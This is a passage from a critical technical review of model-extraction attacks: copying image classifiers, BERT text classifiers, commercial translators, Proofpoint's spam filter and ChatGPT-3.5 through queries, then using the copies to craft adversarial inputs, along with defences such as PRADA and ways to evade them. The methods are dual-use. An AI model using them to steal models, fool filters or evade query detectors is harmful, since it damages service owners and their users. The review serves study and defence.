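The third condition excludes the case that matters most to a defender. Suppose the target classifies every image within the permitted distance correctly. Then no adversarial example exists, so the theorem's conclusion is false and at least one condition must fail. The student would probably learn enough correct answers to become robust in that region too, so that a search for an adversarial example on it would find none. An attacker therefore can't use the guarantee to determine whether a robust target can be broken.

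The theorem also doesn't cover services that return only labels, and it gives no limit on the number of rounds, which could exceed any budget. The proof makes ε small relative to the gap between the student's top two probabilities at the adversarial example, but ε also determines how closely each student must match the target during training. The argument therefore works only if the students are wrong by a clear margin, which a gradient attack that stops just past the decision boundary may not provide.

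In experiments on CIFAR-10, Lukyanov and colleagues needed an average of 32.8 queries to find a first adversarial example with a small student and 530 with a larger one. Square Attack, a direct method that searches at random, needed 368. These averages include only successful attacks. In one setting, where the small student started with five images and the method tried five adversarial examples per round, it always reached its limit on rounds without succeeding.

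More queries hardly improved the student's attacks. 66% succeeded after one round, with 10 images in the student's training set, and 68% after 17 rounds, with 170 images. A network trained on 10 images can't have learned to classify CIFAR-10, so either it matched the target very well around that one image or the target was easy to fool. The comparison did not include random noise, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

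A follow-up by Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, extends the guarantee to targets that return only labels and limits the number of rounds. After each failure, the attacker searches a smaller region around the failed example. If each round shrinks the region by a factor t, the proof needs n rounds, where

t^(n−1) ≤ ε / (δ·γ)

Here δ is the permitted perturbation, γ is an upper bound on how steeply the student's outputs can change, and ε is now a lower bound on half the gap between the student's top two probabilities on its training images. Chistyakova and Pautov used t = 0.99. If δ·γ were 100 times ε, the limit would be about 460 rounds, with a new student trained in each. They still assume that the attack on the student always succeeds, and say this is the assumption they most want to weaken.

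Their experiments compare the method with direct attacks, which *PRADA* does not do. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with only labels from the target and about 500 queries per image, their method and the direct attacks HopSkipJump and GeoDA all succeeded every time. The copy did allow smaller changes to the images. The largest change to any pixel was on average 15% below GeoDA's and less than half of HopSkipJump's. The copy helped more when the target was a vision transformer that returned probabilities. The copy-based method then succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 79% for the better of two direct attacks.

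### Detecting extraction from the spacing of queries

Juuti and colleagues also proposed PRADA, the defence their paper is named after. It looks for extraction in the pattern of a customer's queries, without judging whether any single query is malicious. Distances between natural images tend to follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. An attacker who makes each new image by changing an old one by a fixed amount produces many distances of nearly the same size, which appear as spikes in the distribution.

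For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest stored query in the same predicted class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a normal distribution. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold the owner has chosen.

Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected all prior extraction attacks (Papernot's and Tramèr's), with no false positives on simulated customers who sent digits, traffic signs or random images. On digits, PRADA caught Papernot's attack after 120 queries, soon after the first synthetic ones, and Tramèr's after more than 5,000.

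Their own random-target strategy, whose targeted attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time, was harder to detect. On traffic signs, PRADA missed it at two of the three thresholds they tested, including the one that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

Early detection doesn't always stop the attack, either. PRADA can only detect the change from natural to synthetic images, and by then the attacker has the target's outputs for all the seed images. On traffic signs, those outputs were enough for untargeted attacks to succeed more than 90% of the time.

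Juuti and colleagues describe several ways to escape the detector. An attacker can choose a step size that imitates natural distances, spread the queries over many accounts, or add dummy queries that restore the bell shape. They estimate that dummies would add between three and ten times the original number of queries. This is a lower bound, because it assumes the attacker can make images at the required distances, and several simple ways of doing so failed. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds that an attacker can disguise related queries by transforming the images so that they are no longer close together by PRADA's distance measure.

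Later extraction attacks avoid the pattern. *Knockoff Nets* queries the target with ordinary photographs from unrelated collections, so there are no fixed steps to detect. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA quite insensitive to such images even when they made up 30% of a customer's queries. *ES Attack* (2020) uses synthetic images that start from random noise. PRADA took about 33 hours to check the 300,000 images this attack sent to a digit classifier, and flagged none of them.

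In the follow-up paper *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues, including several members of the PRADA team, trained a separate classifier to recognise queries unlike the target's training data. It detected up to 99% of Knockoff queries. They concede that neither this classifier nor any other existing detector would work against an attacker who has natural images from the same distribution as that data.

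Atli and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of their stolen copies, not the attacks made with them. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments, natural images improved a copy's agreement with the original far more than they improved the transfer of targeted attacks, while synthetic queries near the class boundaries produced the strongest attacks. An attacker who uses only natural images to avoid detection may therefore get an accurate copy that produces weak targeted attacks.

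## Text classifiers built on BERT

Letters can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text classifiers change whole characters or words. An attacker can use a copy of the target to find which words to change. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how often changes that fool the copy also fool the target when both are built on BERT, in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*

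BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large body of text and released in 2018. A company can fine-tune it into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of the company's task. A thief copying the classifier can start from the same public model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed how much this helps. Even random sequences of words worked as queries, and a few hundred dollars' worth of queries produced a copy only slightly worse than the target.

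### Copying four classifiers

He et al. trained their own target models on four public datasets. Two contain customer reviews, which the target sorts by sentiment, and the other two contain news items and blog posts, which it sorts by topic. The simulated service returned a probability for every class. The attacker did not have the target's training texts, so it queried the target with Amazon reviews, or with CNN and Daily Mail articles if the target was trained on AG News. It sent either one or five queries for each text in the target's training set.

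| Dataset | Classes | Queries (one per training text) | Cost at Google's price | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, one query per text | Copy's accuracy, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 5 ratings | 22,142 | $22.10 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Yelp | 2 sentiments | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| AG News | 4 topics | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Blog | 10 topics | 7,098 | $7.10 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |

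The query texts differed from the target's data. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that used similar queries, found that fewer than 3% of the five-word sequences in any of these test sets also appeared in the queries.

The costs are estimates from the prices Google and IBM then charged for text analysis, and IBM's prices were three times Google's. The experiments did not use either company's service. Five queries per training text would cost five times as much, or about $2,600 for Yelp at Google's price. On the Blog classifier, half as many queries as training texts still gave a copy with 84.6% accuracy, but a tenth as many gave one with only 36.8%.

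### Typos on the most sensitive words

The attack itself comes from Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*. BERT splits a text into words or pieces of words and represents each piece w as a list of numbers, its embedding. The attacker can't choose an embedding freely, because it has to belong to some actual piece of text. But they can calculate how sensitive the copy's loss L is to each one, given the correct label y:

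G(w) = ∇_w L(w, y)

The attacker finds the word piece with the largest gradient and puts a typo in the word containing it. The typo may be an inserted, deleted or swapped character, a character from a neighbouring key, a common misspelling, or a phonetic spelling. If no candidate typo changes the copy's answer, the attacker keeps the best one and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of typos.

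Sun and colleagues tested the method on a BERT classifier of film reviews that was right 92.9% of the time. One typo in the word with the largest gradient reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.0%. A typo in a random word reduced it to 86.1%, and one in the word with the smallest gradient reduced it to 91.7%. People who had three seconds to read each sentence noticed the largest-gradient typos in about 16 of 100 sentences.

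Gradient-guided typos lose their advantage over random ones if the attacker makes enough of them. After ten typos, accuracy was 53.0% with gradient guidance and 39.3% with random choice, because the guided method kept returning to words it had already misspelled. He and colleagues don't say how many typos they allowed and did not test random ones.

### Did extraction double the success rate?

He and colleagues compare the typos with three attacks that use no gradients, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which misspell words, replace them with similar ones, or do both. The table gives the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that the target also misclassified:

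| Attack | Queries per training text | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided typos | 1 | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| | 5 | 47.3% | 43.3% | 53.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 1 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 52.9% |
| | 5 | 18.2% | 25.7% | 35.3% | 67.8% |
| TextBugger | 1 | 21.3% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 41.2% |
| | 5 | 21.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 62.7% |
| TextFooler | 1 | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
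| | 5 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 24.9% | 64.4% |

These figures may overstate the share of texts on which an attacker could fool the target. He and colleagues do not report how often the search succeeded on the copy. If it succeeded on 80% of texts and 47.5% of the resulting examples transferred, the attacker would fool the target on 38% of texts. They also do not say whether they excluded texts that the target already misclassified, which make up 14.5% of the Trustpilot test set.

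They write that their attack was more than twice as effective as the others "in the best case", and take this as evidence that the extracted model makes the target more vulnerable. The advantage was that large only over the weaker alternatives. The typos transferred 1.1 to 1.9 times as often as the best of the three alternatives on each dataset.

The other three attacks also used the stolen copy. He and colleagues say they launched them "in the same manner", and their caption defines all the rates as transfer from the extracted model. TextFooler's rate on Blog also rose from 34.7% to 64.4% when the attacker used more queries for extraction, which could not happen if TextFooler had attacked the target directly. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of using gradients, together with any difference in the kinds of edits, but not how much extraction helps.

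The paper's best evidence on whether the target's answers help the attack comes from varying the query budget. Going from one query per training text to five raised the transfer of gradient-guided typos by 7.8 percentage points on Yelp, 6.1 on AG News and 11.6 on Blog. On Trustpilot, where the copy was already almost as accurate as the target, transfer fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. He et al. attribute the gains to the copy's higher fidelity to the target, but they measured only its accuracy. A surrogate trained on more human-labelled texts might have improved too.

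Separately trained classifiers suggest how well an attacker could do without extraction. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 text classifiers and tested attacks between them. On AG News, 39.6% of the examples made by swapping in synonyms on one BERT-family model also fooled another. With TextFooler, which also swaps words, at most 24.9% of the examples made on a stolen copy fooled the original on the same dataset. The attack algorithms differ, and Yuan and colleagues' models shared a labelled training set, so the gap doesn't show that extraction makes attacks less effective. Still, 47.5% on AG News is less impressive when compared with this baseline.

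*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) reports a similar rate for TextFooler, 41% between two models trained on the same Amazon reviews, and calls this low transferability. The rates that He and colleagues call "highly transferable" range from 35.5% to 76.5%, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) repeats their description.

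### When the copy has a different architecture

An attacker may not know which pretrained model the target uses. He and colleagues tested this on AG News with the two sizes of BERT and with two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, using one query per training text:

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
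| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies' accuracies differ by less than two points, while their attacks' transfer rates range from 27.7% to 59.3%. Against the BERT-base target, the larger copy was slightly more accurate, but its attacks transferred about 10 points less often. As with Juuti and colleagues' image classifiers, a copy's ordinary performance is a poor guide to how useful it is for attacks, and attacks transfer better when the copy's design matches the target's.

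Adversarial examples made on a BERT-base copy fooled the BERT-large target less often than the BERT-base target. He et al. infer from the 59.3% that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the match between the copy's architecture and the target's explains the figure better.

A match may help partly because both models divide words the same way. In an example from Sun and colleagues, misspelling "inspire" as "inspird" makes BERT split the word into "ins", "pi" and "rd", which are unrelated to its meaning. Any classifier with BERT's vocabulary splits it the same way, whether or not it is a stolen copy, but RoBERTa and XLNet have their own vocabularies. Yuan and colleagues found that differences in how models divide text reduced transfer more than differences in architecture, embeddings or depth.

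Transfer falls by 11 points when the target is RoBERTa-base instead of BERT-base, although the copy is only one point less accurate. This difference plausibly comes from what BERT models have in common, which the attacker gets by downloading BERT. However, RoBERTa may also be harder to fool with attacks made on any surrogate, since Yuan and colleagues found that, within the BERT family, models pretrained on more data resisted such attacks better.

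### Softened and noisy answers

He and colleagues tried two ways of making the target's answers less useful to a thief. One changes the "temperature" τ in the formula that converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, a low one exaggerates the differences, and at τ = 0 the service in effect returns only a label. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The other defence adds random noise to the probabilities, which can change the answer. The table shows the transfer of gradient-guided typos, with the target's accuracy in brackets where noise might affect it:

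| Defence | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% (85.5%) | 35.5% (95.6%) | 47.5% (94.5%) | 64.9% (97.1%) |
| Labels only (τ = 0) | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |
| Sharper (τ = 0.5) | 50.9% | 20.6% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| Softer (τ = 5) | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Noise 0.05 | 55.0% (85.5%) | 29.2% (95.6%) | 40.3% (94.3%) | 64.0% (96.2%) |
| Noise 0.20 | 49.7% (85.4%) | 25.4% (95.5%) | 35.4% (94.3%) | 52.2% (95.4%) |
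| Noise 0.50 | 28.3% (63.2%) | 16.6% (87.8%) | 20.0% (76.4%) | 32.8% (62.2%) |

Softening the probabilities made the attack work better on all four datasets, probably because it makes the scores of the less likely classes easier to see. *Caliber* (2026), which is about deliberately distorting such scores, notes that a copy can learn from fewer queries when it gets every class's score than when it gets only labels.

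Returning only labels reduced transfer by 8 to 15 points without lowering the target's accuracy, though customers would lose the confidence scores. It barely affected the theft, since the copies' accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Juuti and colleagues saw the same pattern with images. Noise at 0.20 gave no better protection than returning only labels on any dataset, and it slightly lowered the target's accuracy.

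Only the heaviest noise cut transfer by more than returning labels alone did on every dataset, but it also made the target much less accurate. On AG News, transfer fell from 47.5% to 20.0%, while the target's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%. The target then misclassified 23.6% of ordinary texts, more than the share of adversarial examples that transferred. Its error rate also exceeded the transfer rate on Trustpilot and Blog. He et al. must therefore have left out the errors due to noise when they counted successful attacks, but they don't explain how.

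Heavy noise also harmed honest customers more than the thief. The copy of the AG News classifier was 89.0% accurate, almost 13 points better than the noisy service it was trained on. This surprised He et al., who left the explanation to future work. Random errors may largely cancel out over 112,000 training answers, whereas a customer who asks about one text gets one noisy answer.

### Later tests

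He and colleagues presented the paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2021. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later used the same four datasets and a similar extraction method to infer personal details such as age and gender from text. They cite the transfer result but do not test it again.

The closest later test on newer classifiers is *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to classify short texts by emotion or sentiment. The attacker collected the target's labels for 50 texts, grouped the texts and labels into three clusters by meaning, and trained a small surrogate to predict the cluster. The attacker then replaced words with synonyms until the surrogate's prediction changed or the meaning had shifted too far.

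With one altered version of each text, the attack changed the target model's label for 32.0% to 50.8% of texts. If the attacker could try five versions and count any success, the rate rose to between 56.1% and 80.7%. This rate was higher than the best direct attack's in all four comparisons, and the direct attack needed 12 to 17 queries per text. A changed label can be a small error, though, because moving a review from "very positive" to "positive" on the sentiment task counts as a success.

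Wang and colleagues ran the comparison that He and colleagues left out, replacing the extracted surrogate with Anthropic's Claude, which had not learned from the target's labels. The success rate fell by about 23 points on average. This is better evidence that the target's labels help, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the replacement also removed the clustering and substituted a general language model for a small trained classifier. A cleaner test would train the same small classifier on clusters made from another source's labels for the same 50 texts.

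## Two live services: machine translation and an email filter

He and colleagues copied classifiers that they had trained themselves. Around the same time, two other teams copied commercial products that were in use. One team copied the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and measured how often attacks on the copies also worked on the originals. The other copied an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint, but the public accounts of that case give no success rate.

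### Copying the translation services

A translation service returns a sentence without probabilities for the words it chose. Wallace, Stern and Song (*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, 2020) showed that the translated sentences are enough to train a good copy. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a public set of texts with human German translations, and trained a neural network on the German that each service returned. They did not know the services' designs or training data. The services had probably not trained on WMT14, since its terms exclude commercial use and the services translated its training and test sentences about equally well.

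BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The table gives the scores for news articles and for transcribed talks, a kind of text the queries did not include. In the last row, the reference is the service's own translation of the news articles.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
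| News, copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Talks, service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Talks, copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Copy scored against the service | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

At official prices, the translations would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that collecting them from a free demonstration page would take 6,207 hours of computer time but cost about $10. None of these figures includes training the copy.

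They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translation, using about 2.1 million Nepali sentences. The copy scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system. An attacker without Google's translations would therefore have had a much weaker surrogate, so extraction might help attacks most in languages where public systems are much worse than Google's. But the team attacked only the English-to-German services.

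A copy can translate well without closely resembling its target. In local tests on German-to-English translation, two networks trained on the same data from different random weights scored 62.1 for similarity to each other. A copy with the target's design and training sentences scored 69.7 against the target. A copy with a different design, trained on parliamentary debates instead of talks, scored only 63.2, hardly more than the two independent networks. Yet its translations were nearly as good as the target's (33.8 BLEU, against 34.6). Such a copy would be useful for translation, but it might be little better for preparing attacks than a network trained without querying the target. Wallace and colleagues did not test how well attacks prepared on this copy transferred.

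### Which errors carried over

The attacks change a sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The attacker first defines a loss L that is low when the copy produces the output they want. Replacing a token's embedding e with another embedding e' changes the loss by approximately

(e' − e) · ∇L

where the gradient is with respect to e. Since e is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by e'·∇L and look for the lowest value. Swapping a word is a large step, though, so this first-order estimate is unreliable. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the copy on the 50 most promising candidates at each position and kept the replacement with the lowest actual loss.

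They used this method for two attacks on individual sentences. A "targeted flip" changes a few input words to turn one chosen word in the translation into its opposite. The attacker may not insert the opposite word or a synonym for it. In a related example, changing one number in an English sentence about dangerous heat made Google's German translation give the temperature as a mild 22°C. The other attack, "malicious nonsense", scrambles as much of a hostile sentence as possible without changing the copy's translation. The result is mostly gibberish in English but still translates into a threat or an insult in German.

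The team tried both attacks on 200 sentences for each service:

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flips, success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted flips, transfer to the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Malicious nonsense, success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Malicious nonsense, transfer to the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Wallace and colleagues define transfer as the share of attacks successful on the copy that also worked on the service. By that definition, the attacker would succeed on roughly 10 to 19% of all the sentences. But the reported rates don't quite fit the definition, since 22.0% of the 175 successful flips on the Google copy would be 38.5 sentences. The rates may instead be shares of all 200 sentences, which would put the attacker's success rate between 11 and 23%.

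How closely a copy matched its service did not predict how well its attacks transferred. The copy of Google's service resembled its target least, but its malicious nonsense attacks transferred most often. Three services are too few to establish a pattern, though Juuti and colleagues saw something similar with images.

The team also searched for phrases that cause errors when added to any sentence. To find one, they averaged the gradient over many sentences and optimised seven added tokens. One such phrase made Systran's translations almost unrelated to those produced without it, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two versions. Two random seven-token strings gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the optimisation mattered. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences, built from ten openings and ten endings. The team reports no comparison with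 random text for this phrase.

The 76% measures how widely one successful phrase worked, while each transfer rate in the table covers many attacks, one for each sentence, so the two are not comparable. Wallace and colleagues do not say how many phrases they tried first. An attacker who wants a reusable phrase needs only one that transfers and can test several on the service, so a low transfer rate protects less against this kind of attack.

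The attacks worked in April 2020. The team reported them to all three companies and deleted the copies.

### How much the stolen translations helped

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needed Google's translations. They trained a network of the same type on WMT14's human translations, without querying Google, and used it to craft attacks. These transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks from the copy. The two surrogates had the same design and learned from the same English sentences, and differed mainly in whether people or Google had supplied the German. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of extraction much better than the earlier image and BERT experiments did.

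The paper does not say which attack the 8.8% refers to. The copy's success rate was higher by 8.7 percentage points if the attack was malicious nonsense, which fits "about half" better, or by 13.2 points if it was targeted flips. With 200 sentences for each surrogate, either difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Google's answers therefore probably helped, but by an uncertain amount, and the attacker could have had 40 to 50% of the copy's success rate without them.

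It is also unclear whether the help came from Google's answers in particular. Machine translations are simpler and more regular than human ones, and Wallace and colleagues found that networks learn faster from them. A surrogate trained on the output of a free translation program might have gained some of the same advantage. Using the copies of Bing and Systran to attack Google would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't report that test. It also doesn't compare the attacks with a direct search on Google using the same number of queries.

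### Steering the copy in the wrong direction

The same paper proposes a defence in which the service sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead a copy during training. Unlike random noise, the change has a deliberate direction. The relevant gradient here is the one used in training, with respect to the copy's parameters θ instead of its input. For an input x, the service's normal translation y and an alternative ỹ give the gradients

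g = ∇_θ L(x, y) and g̃ = ∇_θ L(x, ỹ)

The service searches for an alternative that is close to y in wording but minimizes the cosine similarity between g̃ and g. Training on this alternative pushes the copy's parameters in a different direction from the one that would best imitate the service.

To find one, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those whose BLEU score against the normal translation is below a threshold. The owner cannot see the copy's parameters, so they calculate the gradients on ten snapshots of their own translation model, saved at different stages of training. The service returns the alternative with the largest angle between the gradients. It keeps the normal translation if no alternative meets the threshold or if the angle is smaller than average, which happened for 62 to 73% of sentences.

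Wallace and colleagues tested the defence on a local target, with an attacker who had the target's design and training sentences. They measured transfer with malicious nonsense:

| Minimum BLEU against the normal translation | BLEU between copy and target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The defence cannot be expected to reduce transfer to zero, because attacks transferred 11.5% of the time even between two networks that the team trained on different halves of the data. Extraction raised the transfer rate by 26.5 percentage points over this rough baseline, and the strongest setting of the defence removed 11 of those points.

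At that setting, the copy's translations were less similar to the target's (53.5) than two independent networks' translations are to each other (62.1), although the altered translations may account for part of the drop. Attacks from the copy still transferred more than twice as often as attacks between the networks trained on separate halves. The copy had apparently kept some of the target's weaknesses even though its wording had become less similar.

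The defence also worsens translations for honest customers. In one setting, the target's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7, so the service gave up 0.8 points to gain a lead of about one point over the copy. The service must also generate 100 alternatives and compute their gradients for every sentence it translates. Wallace and colleagues did not test the defence on a live service or against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

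### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint's email filter wrote numeric scores into the header of messages, the technical part that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint did not offer the filter as a service that outsiders could query, but Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at the consultancy Silent Break Security, used these scores to train a copy. They presented the work in September 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference. The abstract of their talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), covers attackers' uses of machine learning in general and does not name Proofpoint. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released with their code, Pearce and Landers (2019) describe the code's purpose as "stealing scored datasets" and building "a copy-cat model for abuse".

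MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the most detailed account of the steps. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose one score that correlated with the filter's other ratings for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, regardless of their order. They searched this copy offline for words that raised or lowered its score, and used what they found to write malicious emails.

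Outsiders could see the scores because of how some customers had set up their mail systems. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that a customer's mail server might accept a message for a nonexistent address and then return it to the sender with the scores still in the header. An attacker could therefore query the filter by sending such messages and use the returned scores as training labels.

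Like class probabilities, a numeric score provides more information for training the copy than a verdict alone. If adding a word moves an email's score from 400 to 430, the verdict may stay the same, but the copy can still learn that the word helped.

Pearce and Landers learned general facts about words from the copy and applied them to new emails, rather than optimising each email on the copy. In this respect their attack is closer to the reusable phrases in the translation study than to the attacks on images.

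### What the researchers showed on the live filter

According to MITRE, the malicious emails received better scores from the real Proofpoint system, "hence bypassing it". The catalogue entry omits the number of emails, the size of the improvement, the emails' scores before the changes, and whether any of them reached an inbox.

The official vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), uses more careful wording. It confirms that an attacker can build a copy and use it to craft emails with preferable scores, but mentions delivering malicious emails only as the attacker's goal. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the emails as "going undetected by the system", but it classes its entry as an ATLAS case study, so it does not independently confirm MITRE's account. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, another copy of the case, labels it an exercise, meaning that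 researchers, not criminals, carried it out.

There is another reason to be cautious about details that appear only in ATLAS. MITRE writes in its entry on the translation study that the researchers used published papers to identify the services' datasets and model architectures, but Wallace and colleagues say they knew neither.

The evidence therefore supports a claim that knowledge from the copy improved scores on the real filter, by an unknown amount. That the emails would have got past a customer's whole defence is an inference, and Proofpoint disputes it. The company makes several points in its response:

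- The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam.
- The scoring engine behind it handled only spam, while viruses and malware went through other checks.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient, which the company says this technique could not copy.

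These points are plausible, but Proofpoint published no measurements to support them. An interim score can still influence the final decision. Its correlation with the other ratings on the collected emails is not conclusive, because an email written to raise one score may not raise the others. Frequent updates would make a copy less accurate over time, but the company did not say how quickly the importance of individual words changed.

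Proofpoint acknowledged that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected and rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the same number. The rating is low because it includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leak of the scores but not malicious emails getting through. Proofpoint's rating also records that working attack code existed and that the available fix was temporary.

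Customers could make the fix themselves. Proofpoint advised them to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before it reached their own servers, which would stop the returned messages. They could also remove the scores from all headers.

### Full translations and numeric scores

Removing the scores did little harm. Proofpoint says that customers used the header mainly to see scoring results in other software and that the filter worked just as well without it. A translation service cannot withhold its output, because the translations that train the copy are the product its customers want. Its owner can still limit the number of queries or alter the translations.

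A translation also carries more information than a score, because it contains a choice of word at every position, while a score reduces a whole email to one number. Training on 4.5 million translations was enough to reproduce most of a service's ability. A copy trained on scores learns which words the filter favours, but it may not be able to do the filter's job. That may be enough for an attacker who, like Pearce and Landers, wants to influence the score. The public accounts do not report how accurately their copy predicted the filter's scores.

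The accounts of the Proofpoint case also report no test with a surrogate trained without the filter's scores. A spam filter trained on public collections of junk mail would probably have learned many of the same words. Some of the favourable words that MITRE lists have no obvious connection with legitimate email, so the copy may have picked up peculiarities of Proofpoint's filter. These words could equally be errors of the copy, since MITRE's entry does not record whether each one changed the real score. An attacker who could read that score could also have adjusted an email and checked it directly, without training a copy. Using a copy would then only have reduced the number of messages sent through the real filter, and nobody can calculate how many fewer were needed without knowing how many emails were sent.

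## Model Leeching: the 11-point gain against GPT-3.5

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues at Lancaster University tried the same kind of attack on a large language model. They copied one skill of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, a general-purpose model that OpenAI sold access to, and used the copy to choose texts that would mislead the original. They report that this raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT by 11 percentage points. The gain is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't establish that stealing the model caused it.

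### Copying one skill for $50

To copy ChatGPT's reading comprehension, Birch and colleagues used about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. People wrote these questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a word or phrase in its paragraph. The team sent ChatGPT every question with its paragraph and asked for the exact answer and the sentence containing it, in a fixed format that software could read. ChatGPT could also reply that it was unsure.

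The 100,000 queries took 48 hours and cost $50. Connection errors or unusable replies caused 16,665 of them to fail, which left 83,335 answers. The team used 76,130 of these for training and kept 7,205 for evaluation.

Model Leeching trained copies from six public models of the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. For comparison, it also trained the same six on SQuAD's human answers. The best copy was a RoBERTa-Large model. In the table, exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

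| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT against the human answers | 74% | 87% |
| Copy against the human answers | 75% | 87% |
| Copy against ChatGPT's answers | 73% | 87% |

The copies agreed with ChatGPT more often than the models trained on human answers did, but by at most 10.49% on exact match and 5% on F1. The smaller difference on F1 suggests that the copies partly learned how ChatGPT words an answer, such as how much of a phrase it quotes, which would be of little use for an attack.

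Birch and colleagues note that a commercial labelling service would have charged about $3,600 for the same work. But SQuAD's questions come with human answers, so this attacker could have trained an equally accurate model without paying for any queries. Extraction was worth the $50 to the attack only if ChatGPT's answers revealed something about ChatGPT's weaknesses.

### How AddSent misleads a model

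The attack is a modified form of AddSent, which Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* to test whether models understand what they read. It adds a fluent but false sentence to the end of a paragraph. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but is about something else, so the correct answer doesn't change.

In an example from Birch and colleagues, a paragraph about the Amazon rainforest describes a prediction by the Woods Hole Research Center. The question is which organisation predicted that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought. AddSent constructs the misleading sentence, or distractor, in four steps:

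1. It replaces important words in the question with related ones, so that the new sentence can't be a correct answer. Here "Amazon" becomes "Bezos".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case the organisation "Stark Industries".
3. It combines the two into a statement using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is that Stark Industries predicted the Bezos forest could survive only three years of drought.
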